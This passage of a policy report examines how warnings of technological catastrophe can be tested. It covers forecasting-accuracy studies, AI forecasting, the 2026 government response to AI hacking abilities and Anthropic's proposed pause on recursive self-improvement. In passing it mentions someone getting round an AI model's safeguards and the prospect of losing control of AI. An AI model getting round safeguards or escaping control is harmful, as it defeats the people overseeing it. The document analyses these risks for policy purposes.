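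Even the forecasts made on the older map used some hindsight. The team chose the weights in its score using forecasts from 2013 and 2014, after it knew which topics had grown, and then reported the results for 2014. It also set the number of topics to flag at about one and a half times the number that turned out to grow. These choices probably made little difference, because there were only four weights and the share of fast-growing topics is fairly steady. But an office using the method on live data would probably do somewhat worse.

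*AI Research Funding Portfolios and Extreme Growth* applied the method to 55,975 topics and flagged 3 to 4 percent of them, so a government using the method would have roughly 2,000 topics to read about.

Language models make leakage much harder to avoid. A researcher can tell a 2026 model to pretend that it is 2019 and estimate the chance of a pandemic, but the model's training data included Covid. *A Dynamic Benchmark of AI Forecasting Capabilities* (2024) describes an earlier team's test, which used questions whose answers became known between June 2023 and January 2024. Within months, the newest models had training data from after those dates, so the questions could no longer test them fairly. The paper's own benchmark, ForecastBench, avoids the problem by constantly adding questions about events that haven't happened yet, so researchers again have to wait for the answers.

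Ai2, an American research institute, and the University of Chicago built a benchmark in which models receive the scientific record up to a fixed date and predict what comes next. In a simulated year of AI research, the resulting papers were less diverse than they should have been. This is a weakness if such a model is meant to anticipate unusual results like nuclear fission.

### Right about what, wrong about when

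Forecasts published decades ago can't have been influenced by knowledge of what happened later. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) collected 81 forecasts about ground warfare in roughly 2020, from five sources written between 1991 and 2000, including a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists judged whether each technology now existed, giving partial credit for near matches. The average score was 0.76. Forecasts about sensors, cyber warfare and command systems averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, armour and vehicles averaged 0.65.

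The test was generous, however, because a technology counted if any advanced country had a fully tested system, even one that had existed for years. For example, one forecast was that a tank munition would be laser-guided, but Soviet tanks could already fire laser-guided missiles in the 1980s. The list also included opposing forecasts, which made it likely that at least one would be counted as correct. Two sources expected combat aircraft to carry lasers that could destroy other aircraft, while another expected no laser weapons on air or ground platforms.

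Kott and Perconti also didn't count the technologies that all five sources missed, which they call a more profound limitation than the vagueness of the forecasts. They left out nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

Accuracy is much lower when forecasts must also get the date right. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, assessed 300 forecasts and counted one as successful only if the event happened close to the predicted date. They allowed an error of 30 percent of the forecast period, or three years either way for a ten-year forecast. By this rule, the CIA's July 1948 estimate of mid-1953 for the first Soviet bomb would have been successful only if the test had happened between 1952 and 1954. About 38 percent of forecasts looking up to ten years ahead succeeded, compared with 14 percent of longer ones.

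The 76 percent and 14 percent figures measure different things. Fye and colleagues found that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when. A monitoring office could therefore ask specialists what to worry about and use trend data to estimate the timing. It couldn't correct its dates by shifting them all in the same direction, because the events came early about as often as they came late.

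A follow-up study, *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018), examined forecasts of ten years or more from 16 documents, including the American intelligence report *Global Trends 2015*. These forecasts beat uninformed guesses, and trend analysis again did better than expert opinion, but forecasts for more than 20 years ahead were no less accurate than those for ten. The sample included population, food and energy, which may be easier to predict over long periods than new technology. Mullins could check only 435 of the 761 usable forecasts, which suggests that many official predictions can never be checked.

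Forecasts about computing tend to be unusually accurate. *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (Albright, 2002) reviewed 100 predictions from 1967 and judged fewer than half of them good and timely, compared with about 80 percent of those about computers and communications. Albright attributed the difference to the fact that computers were already getting steadily better and cheaper in 1967. Forecasters did well by extending that trend, but extending a trend would not have helped anyone foresee nuclear fission.

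### Canada's scorecard

The best evidence about working intelligence analysts comes from *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014), which scored 1,514 forecasts by 15 Canadian government analysts who covered the Middle East and Africa from 2005 to 2011. Each forecast had a probability in internal drafts. A typical one might give a 1 in 10 chance that either of two countries would start a war within six months. Outside experts then determined what had happened.

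The analysts were on the right side of 50 percent in 94 percent of cases. Their Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.074, compared with 0.240 for someone who knew how often the events occurred overall and gave that figure every time. The analysts were also underconfident, meaning that when they called events likely, those events happened even more often than they had said.

About a fifth of the numerical forecasts were too vague to score clearly, so Mandel and Barnes left them out of the main results. Including them with partial scores raised the Brier score only to 0.090, so the two hadn't just removed the inaccurate forecasts.

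These events were much easier to score than catastrophes. The figure of 0.240 implies that either about 40 or about 60 percent of the forecast events happened, and the forecasts looked no more than about a year ahead. The analysts also chose their own subjects, so an event that none of them had considered wouldn't appear in the data as an error.

Correcting forecasts for underconfidence would be risky in catastrophe warning. Mandel and Barnes showed that making forecasts more extreme, so that 90 percent became 100 and 10 percent became zero, brought them closer to outcomes on average. But a 10 percent chance of a deadly epidemic is a serious warning, and this correction would change it to zero.

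Mandel and Irwin found that the Canadian forecasts were accurate whether or not the analysts gave numbers, but that much of this accuracy was lost when readers had to decide for themselves what a phrase such as "likely" meant.

| Study | What it measured | How far ahead | What it left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klavans and colleagues | Fast growth in research topics | 3 years | Whether the research was dangerous |
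| Kott and Perconti | Whether a military technology existed | 20 to 30 years | Missed technologies and weapons of mass destruction |
| Fye and colleagues | Whether a technology arrived near the predicted date | 1 year to more than 10 | Technologies that nobody had forecast |
| Mandel and Barnes | Probabilities of political events | Up to about a year | Events the analysts hadn't considered |

### Forecasting tournaments

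Forecasting tournaments come closer to a fair test, because the organisers set the questions and record the forecasts in advance. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015), by Philip Tetlock and colleagues, reports on a two-year contest in which 743 people made more than 150,000 forecasts about 199 world events. Some people were consistently more accurate than others, and training in probability and working in teams both improved accuracy.

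IARPA then ran SciCast, a science and technology tournament with more than 10,000 participants and over 700 questions, from 2013 to 2015. It worked as a prediction market, which gives more influence to people with good records. IARPA says SciCast beat "current accuracy benchmarks by up to 40%", but doesn't say which benchmarks, and 40% is only the best case. The sample questions include the price of Google's smart glasses and whether a defence research project would enter its next phase. Somebody was already planning these things, so such questions don't test the ability to notice a danger that nobody has listed.

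A 2022 tournament asked about catastrophe more directly. Its 169 participants included specialists and *superforecasters*, people with the best records in earlier contests, and its questions ranged from near-term technology to human extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the results for the first 38 of 172 questions. Specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups failed to beat simple rules that assumed either no change or a continuation of the past trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it still didn't beat the trend rule.

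People's accuracy on the short-term questions had almost no relation to their views on long-term risks, and both the worried and the unworried included good forecasters. Checking who did best on those questions therefore gives an official little help in deciding whom to believe about human extinction.

AI systems have nearly caught up with the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of only 0.26 points a question, far too little to rule out chance. In 2025 the professionals had led by as much as 20 points. An office could therefore get thousands of decent forecasts cheaply. A year before writing *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), de Neufville had thought language models might be the wrong tool for forecasting.

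Officials often need answers to conditional questions, such as how much the risk would fall if they restricted a material. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI did significantly worse on these questions about a year ago, and that experts still think it trails top superforecasters. AI forecasters have also underestimated progress in AI.

### How forecasters misjudged AI

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scored 18 months of AI forecasts in October 2026. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most. AI experts had underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. Todd included his own forecasts, which were bolder than most.

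| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Actual result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

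The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, and their median estimate was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one in September 2026. Todd had given AI a 7 percent chance of solving one by the end of 2027.

Todd's review scores forecasts that he chose to discuss, and it is not a controlled study. Many of the misses also have the same cause. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and forecasters in early 2025 didn't know whether the faster pace would last. Many assumed a pace between the old trend and the new one. The faster pace continued, so they were wrong on every benchmark at once. A dozen such misses are therefore much weaker evidence than a dozen independent ones.

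Other reviews are more favorable to forecasters. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40 percent, which was almost exactly right. The largest error was on Cybench, a test of hacking ability, where the median forecast was 20 points too low. An earlier survey of AI scientists covered 32 milestones, and Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judged it "just right" six years later. Forecasters sometimes overestimate technology, too. In the 2022 tournament, they expected machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 as the machines actually did.

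Still, some of the best forecasts in Todd's results came from people with inside knowledge and a financial interest in optimism, so officials shouldn't dismiss such people just because of their motives. The results also show that forecasters need much wider ranges, which matters because preparing for a catastrophe depends more on the far end of the range than on the middle. *Forecasting AI 2025 update* (Carlini, 2025) asked readers for ranges they were 90 percent sure would contain the answer. On one question about programming contests, the ranges overlapped so little that at most half could be right.

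### Why warnings of catastrophe resist testing

Catastrophes are too rare to provide a good sample for testing a monitoring system. If five had occurred, a system that catches 80 percent of them on average would have about a 74 percent chance of catching at least four. A system that flagged cases by tossing a coin would have a 19 percent chance of doing the same, so this result wouldn't prove that the system works. A period without catastrophes is also limited evidence, since thirty quiet years are compatible with an annual risk of almost 10 percent.

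The usual scores also barely distinguish a skilled analyst from someone who ignores the risk. In the earlier example of 100,000 hypothetical research projects, 1 in 1,000 leads to disaster. Someone who gives every project a zero chance of disaster gets a Brier score of 0.00100, where lower is better. An analyst whose indicator catches 80 percent of the disasters, and who gives the correct probability every time, scores 0.00099. A *logarithmic score* separates them better because it gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigned zero probability to an event that happens.

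An agency could measure its false alarm rate within a year or two, long before it learned its hit rate, and for rare dangers the false alarm rate usually matters more. If 3,000 harmless cases set off 150 alerts, the rate is 5 percent, give or take about one point. But somebody has to establish that the cases really were harmless, and a government may hide the outcome. If an analyst in 1985 had suspected that Soviet plague research was for weapons, the suspicion would probably have been scored as a false alarm, and the score would have stayed wrong for years.

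A good warning can also prevent the event it predicts. Vanston observes in *Better forecasts* that the best forecasts often don't come true for this reason, and the National Academies argued in 2010 that a forecast can succeed without being accurate. If nobody has made a mirror bacterium by 2040, the scientists who warned about it can credit their warning, but sceptics can argue that nobody was ever close to making one.

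They may both be sincere, but an office whose warnings are always wrong could make the same excuse. A monitoring office should therefore record in advance what it expects to happen if nobody acts, and what people would find along the way. For mirror bacteria, it might predict that by 2032 at least two groups will have applied for funding to build one. Funders could check this prediction even if they refused every application.

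### Substitutes for a real catastrophe

Near misses, such as the AI incidents of summer 2026, happen more often than disasters. To learn from them, an office would have to check what its indicators showed beforehand. If companies also counted the tests that had the same three conditions, including a path to the internet, but ended safely, analysts could estimate how often that combination leads to an incident. But people notice only some near misses, and those may differ from the events that become disasters.

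Evaluators can measure a hit rate directly by planting test signals. Airports, for example, occasionally project a fake weapon onto the X-ray image of a real bag. *Analysis of noise and bias errors in intelligence information systems* describes a similar test for intelligence analysts. The researchers wrote a scenario in which they knew how important each report was on a scale of 1 to 5. When a report deserved a 4 or 5, analysts scored a hit if they rated it 4 or 5 and a miss if they rated it lower.

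To test its analysts, a monitoring office could add invented purchase records or research abstracts to its internal copy of the data. If the analysts caught 45 of 60 invented items, their true hit rate would probably be between 63 and 84 percent. The items would have to look realistic, and a supervisor would have to withdraw them before they reached a minister. The test would show only whether analysts could find dangers that its designers had thought of.

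Less dangerous technologies provide more events to test forecasts against. An office that claims it can spot a new weapon early could first try to predict new illegal drugs or the next popular kind of malware. Failure would cast doubt on the claim, but success might not carry over to weapons, because accuracy varies so much between subjects. Klavans and colleagues' growth forecasts were more accurate in computing than in infectious disease, and the forecasts in Kott and Perconti's sample were more accurate for sensors than for guns.

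Experts can judge an analyst's reasoning before the outcome is known. In *Better Together*, 15 trained raters applied American intelligence standards to 64 reports about invented problems. Individual raters were unreliable, but their average ratings had good reliability, and the study recommends using at least three raters. Agreement that the reasoning is good doesn't guarantee that the warnings are accurate. *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* (Mandel and Tetlock, 2018) argues that agencies adopted many of their standards without testing whether they work, and that some may make analysis worse. An agency could test its standards by checking whether its best-rated reports also contain its most accurate short-term forecasts.

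Exercises test what happens after somebody notices a warning sign. Organisers can give a junior analyst a report and time how long it takes to reach someone with the power to act. Exercises are much less useful for testing detection, because every participant knows that something is about to go wrong.

Planting signals seems the best of these tests, especially if the office also counts its real false alarms. Together, the two would give it rough figures for its detection rate and false alarm rate, at least for known dangers. It also needs the base rate, which it would still have to guess.

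### What an agency could publish

Canada has shown that an intelligence service can publish its forecasting record without revealing its secrets. The government published *A quantitative assessment of the quality of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel, Barnes and Richards, 2013), a technical report on 1,422 forecasts. It later released data on the 1,514 forecasts in the 2014 study. The dataset, *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (2026), gives each forecast's probability, outcome and time allowed, along with ratings of its difficulty and importance.

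A technology warning office could do something similar every year, after a delay if necessary. It could report how many cases it watched, how many alerts it raised and how many it later withdrew. It could group its forecasts by probability, so that readers could see whether events it had called 10 percent likely happened about 10 percent of the time. It should also state how many forecasts it left out because they were too vague to score.

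Probabilities matter here because a simple count of successes can mislead. The State of AI Report, an annual review, publicly grades its own predictions and lists 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses from 2018 to 2025. That 48 percent hit rate could be excellent if the predictions were bold, or poor if they were safe.

An outside panel could help identify what the agency missed by listing the most important advances of the past year. The agency would then give the date it first reported each one, or say that it hadn't. It could also publish total results from its tests with planted signals, without describing the signals, so that an adversary would learn little about its blind spots.

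Some forecasts have to stay secret for years. An agency can still prove when it made them by publishing a digital fingerprint of each one, a string of characters that a computer calculates from the text. Nobody can work back from a well-made fingerprint to the forecast, but changing a single word of the forecast changes the fingerprint. When the agency releases the text, anyone can check that it matches the fingerprint. The agency would have to release all the forecasts it had published fingerprints for, though. Otherwise it could publish fingerprints for one forecast of war and another of peace, then reveal only the forecast that came true.

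## When do governments act on a warning, and what harm can monitoring do?

Governments often respond late even when they have been warned, or respond in a way they soon regret. In 2026 the American government reacted to AI's new hacking abilities within about two months, which is quick by historical standards, but it withdrew its most drastic measure after 18 days. Monitoring can also do harm. Mistaken estimates have contributed to arms races, and an American campaign against Chinese espionage frightened many scientists who had done nothing wrong.

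### Who missed the signals at Pearl Harbor?

American code-breakers were reading Japan's diplomatic cables well before the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941. In one message from September, Tokyo asked its consulate in Honolulu to divide the harbour into five areas and report which ships lay in each. In hindsight this looked like a plan for a bombing raid, but at the time officials could read it as routine diligence because Tokyo was also asking about ships in Panama, Manila and other ports.

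The historian Roberta Wohlstetter used this case in *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962) to argue that true signals are usually present before a surprise but are hidden by noise, the far larger number of reports that are misleading or unrelated. She blamed the failure on "a plethora of irrelevant" material rather than a lack of relevant material. If she is right, collecting more information can make warning worse unless analysts also get better at sorting it.

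The historian David Kahn later objected that no intercepted message had mentioned an attack on Pearl Harbor, and that the real problem was too little intelligence collection. Both views could be right, because the cables were good evidence that war was close but gave little indication of where it would begin.

Even the good evidence led to a bad response. On 27 November Washington warned its commanders in Hawaii that Japan might attack at any moment. The army commander, General Walter Short, thought sabotage was the main danger and had his aircraft parked close together so that guards could watch them, which made them easy for bombers to hit. He reported his sabotage precautions to Washington, and nobody there told him he had misunderstood the warning.

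Short's mistake fits an argument that the political scientist Richard Betts made in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978). He wrote that in the best-known intelligence failures, the leaders who used the intelligence made the worst mistakes most often, analysts sometimes made them, and the people who collected the information seldom did. In 1941, for example, Stalin dismissed dozens of reports that Germany was about to invade.

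Betts doubted that reorganising agencies would fix this, because most remedies have drawbacks. Lowering the threshold for a warning means more false alarms, and an official whose job is to argue the opposite case soon becomes easy to ignore. One weakness of his argument is that almost any failure can look like the leader's fault once everyone knows which report was true.

### What false alarms do to attention

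In the spring of 1973 Israel partly mobilised its army because Egypt seemed to be preparing for war, but no attack came. Egypt called up and released its reservists repeatedly that year, and when similar signs appeared in the autumn, Israel did not order a large mobilisation until the morning of 6 October. Egypt and Syria attacked that afternoon. The spring alert may have been a correct warning that deterred Egypt, but it was remembered as an expensive mistake.

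Weather forecasting offers better data on false alarms. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. In areas where the false-alarm rate was one standard deviation higher, a tornado killed 12 to 29 percent more people than otherwise expected. This is a correlation, but the obvious explanation is that residents had stopped taking cover.

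A small effect of this kind adds up when the danger is rare. In the earlier example of 100,000 research projects, the indicator caught 80 percent of the dangerous ones and raised about 62 false alerts for each true one. Suppose each false alert makes an official 1 percent less likely to respond to the next alert. After 62 false alerts, the official is about 54 percent (0.99⁶²) as likely to respond as at the start. The government would then act on about 43 percent of the dangerous projects, even though the office still detects 80 percent of them.

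### The summer of 2026

On 22 June 2026 the heads of six cyber agencies in the Five Eyes alliance (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Britain and the United States) issued a joint warning. They predicted that leading AI models would exceed the industry's expectations and transform both cyber attack and defence. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote. They told company leaders to take systems off the internet where possible, install security updates faster, replace unsupported software, tighten access and rehearse for a break-in.

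The agencies named no model and gave no evidence, but the background was fairly clear. In April Anthropic had offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected companies and agencies, so that they could fix their own software first, and British testers had watched it complete an attack on a simulated network. *Five Eyes Warns of AI Threat, Urges Companies to Adopt AI* (Berger, 2026) quotes the Financial Times's complaint that the agencies did not make clear what governments themselves were doing.

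That is a fair criticism of the statement. But the American government had already done a good deal by then, and some of it went further than the agencies had advised.

| Date in 2026 | What the American government did |
|---|---|
| 21 May | Postponed the signing of an order on testing AI models |
| 2 June | Issued the order, with a shorter period for government review |
| 10 June | Told federal agencies to fix the most dangerous software flaws within three days |
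| 12 June | Barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 |
| 26 June | Let selected American companies and agencies use Mythos 5 |
| 30 June | Lifted the restrictions on both models |

The June order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), also told officials to set up a clearing house where government and industry could find software flaws and distribute fixes. According to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, the White House postponed a signing planned for May over worries about American competitiveness, and the final order cut the earlier version's review period from 90 days to 30.

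The patching rule was the most practical of these measures. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian government networks, gave AI as one reason for the rule, because it might reduce the time attackers need to exploit a flaw once its fix is public (CISA (2026)). An official told reporters that CISA had chosen a three-day deadline over a one-day deadline because agencies could meet it (Nextgov's *CISA directive revamps how agencies prioritize vulnerable systems* (2026)).

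But agencies had 180 days to adopt the new deadline, The Record reported, which gave them until 7 December. That was about eight months after Mythos Preview appeared, and defenders may have only about half a year before anyone can download a similar model. An agency that took the full 180 days may therefore have spent most or all of its lead time preparing to meet the new deadline.

The restriction on Anthropic's models was much faster and much less well prepared. The company received the directive at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and switched both models off for everybody, because the directive covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign staff. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that someone had found a way round Fable's safeguards, but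 it said the demonstration it reviewed had turned up only a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could find.

That is one side's account. The government had not published the directive when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* examined it, so outsiders could not tell whether officials knew of something worse.

Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) calls the policy volatile and points out that it shut out foreign safety institutes and allied defenders. The European Union lost the access to Mythos that Anthropic had offered it days earlier. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Washington also asked OpenAI to limit access to its next model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners.

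The warning about AI and hacking was hard to miss, and officials had heard it, so noise does not explain much of their response. They disagreed about what they were protecting. Some were most afraid of attacks, and others of losing the lead to China.

The agencies' forecast has held up fairly well so far. Just over five months later, an OpenAI model broke into Britain's hardest simulated network in every attempt. That result doesn't show whether AI has transformed real attacks, and the agencies' statement included no measure for checking this.

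### Responses agreed in advance

Governments can avoid some of this improvisation by deciding beforehand which signal will trigger which step. Under the patching rule, for example, agencies ask whether a flaw is exposed to the internet, whether attackers already use it, whether they can automate the attack, and how much control it gives them. According to The Record, agencies have 72 hours to fix a flaw that meets three of the four tests.

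Speed is the main benefit, and evidence from disaster relief suggests that it matters. In July 2020 a flood forecast for Bangladesh crossed a threshold that the United Nations had set in advance, and the UN released $5.2 million before the water peaked. *Anticipatory Cash Transfers in Climate Disaster Response* (Pople, Hill and colleagues, 2021) found that households that received the money were 36 percent less likely to go a day without eating during the flood.

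A badly chosen threshold can automatically block help. The World Bank created an insurance scheme for epidemics in 2017. It paid nothing for the Ebola outbreak that began in Congo the next year and killed more than 2,200 people, because the rules required at least 20 deaths in a second country and the outbreak stayed mostly within Congo. The designers had set a fixed threshold because they needed a rule that investors could price.

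People also try to reinterpret a trigger when it is about to have consequences they don't want. In spring 2009 a new strain of influenza was close to meeting the World Health Organization's definition of a pandemic, which depended on how far a virus had spread. Some European governments had contracts to buy vaccine once the organisation declared a pandemic. In May, Britain, Japan and others urged the organisation to consider severity too. It declared a pandemic on 11 June. The strain turned out to be mild for most people, and critics accused the organisation of raising a false alarm.

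Those governments had a point about severity, but it would have been more convincing if they had made it before the outbreak. When governments agree on a trigger in advance, the decision is still political, but they argue about it before they know who will lose by it, which is probably the most one can hope for.

The White House's June order shows how weak such an agreement can be. It directs the National Security Agency to set a threshold of hacking ability using classified tests. A developer whose model exceeds the threshold can give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. This step is voluntary, and the order rules out using it as a basis for compulsory licences. Yet ten days later, weeks before the threshold was due, the government still cut off foreign users' access to two models. In July, Fortune (2026) judged that the United States was still, in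 effect, running a licensing regime.

### Amodei's waiting period

In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed more demanding triggers in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which sets out five principles for a law covering the leading AI companies. The companies would have to assess risks, submit to outside tests and let independent evaluators work inside them. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, the government could block a model's training or release if the model's abilities passed set thresholds without matching gains in safety and security.

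The remaining principle is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. After a company trained a significantly more capable model, it would have to wait before using that model to improve later ones. Amodei suggested an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could lengthen. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds a 14-day wait per model generation hopelessly inadequate. He calculates that if we are six generations from losing control, the waits would delay it by a total of 84 days. He thinks a company that believes it may destroy the world should stop, regardless of what its rivals do.

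Even 84 days is too generous, as Häggström half concedes, because the sum assumes that no progress happens during the wait. Researchers would go on working with the old model. If the new one would make them *s* times faster, a wait of *w* days leaves them (*s* − 1) × *w* days of old-style work behind. They then catch up at the new speed, so the real delay is

delay = *w* × (1 − 1/*s*)

| Speed with the new model | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a 90-day wait |
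|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 1.3 days | 8 days |
| 1.5 times | 4.7 days | 30 days |
| 2 times | 7 days | 45 days |
| 10 times | 12.6 days | 81 days |

The required wait burdens a company very little when models improve gradually and most when a new model is a large advance, which is sensible for a rule meant to slow runaway progress. The wait also gives testers time. Britain's AI Security Institute had four days with GPT-6.2 Astra in November, and 14 days would have been a real improvement.

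The wording of the trigger is a bigger problem than the number of days. Under the voluntary version, Anthropic decides which models advance the frontier. Under a law, companies would have good reason to present each model as a modest step, so an agency would need a measure of "significantly greater" ability that companies could not easily manipulate.

Critics have attacked Amodei's motives as much as his numbers. David Sacks, a White House adviser, called the plan regulatory capture, meaning that a leading company would shape the rules to suit itself (AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026)). In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a reply to an earlier essay, Karpf (2026) asks whether the industry should police itself at all and notes that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*,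 Mowshowitz (2026) supports much of the proposed law but considers even Anthropic's best practices far short of what the danger requires.

Some evidence suggests that delay is useful. Anthropic also put off training its next model by at least six weeks, which Amodei said helped its staff find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in the company's own systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The same report links investor pressure to the gap between the 14 days Anthropic adopted and the 60 to 90 that Amodei recommends. That gap is the best argument for putting a trigger into law, since a company that waits alone gives its competitors time to gain on it.

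### Wrong warnings and arms races

Fear of a German bomb helped start the American bomb programme. A later mistake, about Soviet missiles, was less excusable. In 1958 American intelligence thought that the Soviet Union might have 500 intercontinental missiles within a few years. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president on this "missile gap", and satellite photographs taken in 1961 showed that the Soviets had only a handful. His administration still built 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The air force and Congress had other reasons for wanting more missiles, but the false estimate had made a large build-up seem like common sense.

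Satellites eventually corrected the estimate, so one response is to monitor more, and sooner. Monitoring works better for missiles in a field than for software. Governments can also tell a rival what worries them and ask about it. Amodei's essay welcomes White House steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline cannot prove that the other side is telling the truth, but it lets officials ask about an ambiguous report instead of assuming the worst.

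### Suspicion by nationality

In November 2018 the US Justice Department launched the China Initiative to prosecute economic espionage and the theft of trade secrets. Some of the spying it was meant to stop was real. In 2021 a jury convicted Yanjun Xu, a Chinese intelligence officer, of trying to steal aircraft engine technology.

But prosecutors also charged many academics, usually with failing to disclose Chinese funding or posts. Reporters at MIT Technology Review counted 77 cases under the initiative by December 2021. Nearly 90 percent of the defendants were of Chinese heritage, and only about a quarter had been convicted. A judge acquitted Anming Hu, an engineer in Tennessee, and prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen of MIT a year after his arrest. The department ended the initiative in February 2022. Its national security chief, Matthew Olsen, said he had found no bias in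 the prosecutors' decisions, but that grouping the cases under China's name had created a harmful perception of bias.

The effects spread well beyond the defendants. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2023) surveyed about 1,300 American academics of Chinese descent, and 72 percent said they did not feel safe as researchers. Academics who felt unsafe may have been more likely to respond, so the true share could be lower.

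Nationality is a poor indicator of spying because it flags so many people. Suppose 20 of 100,000 scientists from one country are passing on secrets. An investigation that wrongly implicates 1 percent of the innocent scientists will accuse about 1,000 of them, or 50 for every spy. Investigators would do better to look for conduct that is much rarer among innocent scientists, such as hiding a contract.

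A government that wants early notice of Chinese advances needs people who can read Chinese technical reports and talk to the researchers who write them, and such a campaign often drives these people away. The directive of 12 June 2026 also relied on nationality, and the people it locked out included cyber defenders from allied countries.

### Watching researchers and companies at home

Scientists who expect trouble from a finding may avoid the subject or keep the result to themselves, but the evidence for this is mixed. After the anthrax letters of 2001, the United States required background checks and registration for work on listed pathogens. Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues (2010) looked at research on anthrax and Ebola and found no general decline in the number of papers, but each paper took roughly two to five times as much funding as before. Those rules imposed a lot of paperwork,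 so the study is better evidence about regulation than about quiet observation.

AI companies may respond differently, because they choose what to look for in their own models. Anthropic complained that one narrow flaw had been enough for the government to recall a product with hundreds of millions of users. If such recalls became normal, companies would have a reason to test less thoroughly or record less. Aviation has partly addressed this problem since the 1970s by letting American pilots report their own mistakes confidentially to NASA, which has no power to punish them. The aviation regulator usually waives penalties for unintentional violations. A similar system for AI incidents would have to exclude deliberate wrongdoing, or companies could use it to avoid punishment.

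Intelligence agencies face legal limits at home. The 1947 law that created the CIA denied it police powers and any internal security role. In the late 1960s the agency nevertheless began an operation called CHAOS to look for foreign influence on the anti-war movement, and it compiled files on about 7,200 Americans and an index of some 300,000 names. Congressional investigators exposed this and other abuses in the 1970s, and stricter rules followed.

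Those limits leave a gap when the danger is in a domestic laboratory, but governments can fill it without spying. The American health and agriculture departments, for example, run the Federal Select Agent Program, which registers and inspects laboratories that hold listed pathogens, under published rules. The United States has no close equivalent for AI. The June order works around this by letting companies volunteer their models to the National Security Agency, so it cannot reach companies that decline.

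### Drawing attention to a danger

A true warning can also alert people who want to cause harm to a new way of doing it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this an *information hazard* in 2011, meaning a risk that arises from spreading true information. At least one case is documented. Ayman al-Zawahiri, then al-Qaeda's second-in-command, wrote in a 1999 memo that his group had become aware of biological weapons only when "the enemy drew our attention to them" by worrying about them in public. A reporter later found the memo on a computer in Kabul.

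Software updates create the same problem every week. Defenders learn about a flaw from a security update, but attackers can find the same flaw by comparing the old and new versions of the program. Publishing the fix is still right because the flaw would otherwise stay open, but the benefit depends on how quickly people install it. A warning helps attackers more than defenders if it comes before defenders can act on it.

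Secrecy can also do harm, as it did with the Maud Report in Moscow. The scientists who warned about mirror bacteria published because they needed hundreds of colleagues to stop, and they could not have asked them privately. Before publishing a detail, it is useful to ask whether the people who have to respond need it. Funders, for example, need to know which kind of experiment to refuse, but seldom how it would work.
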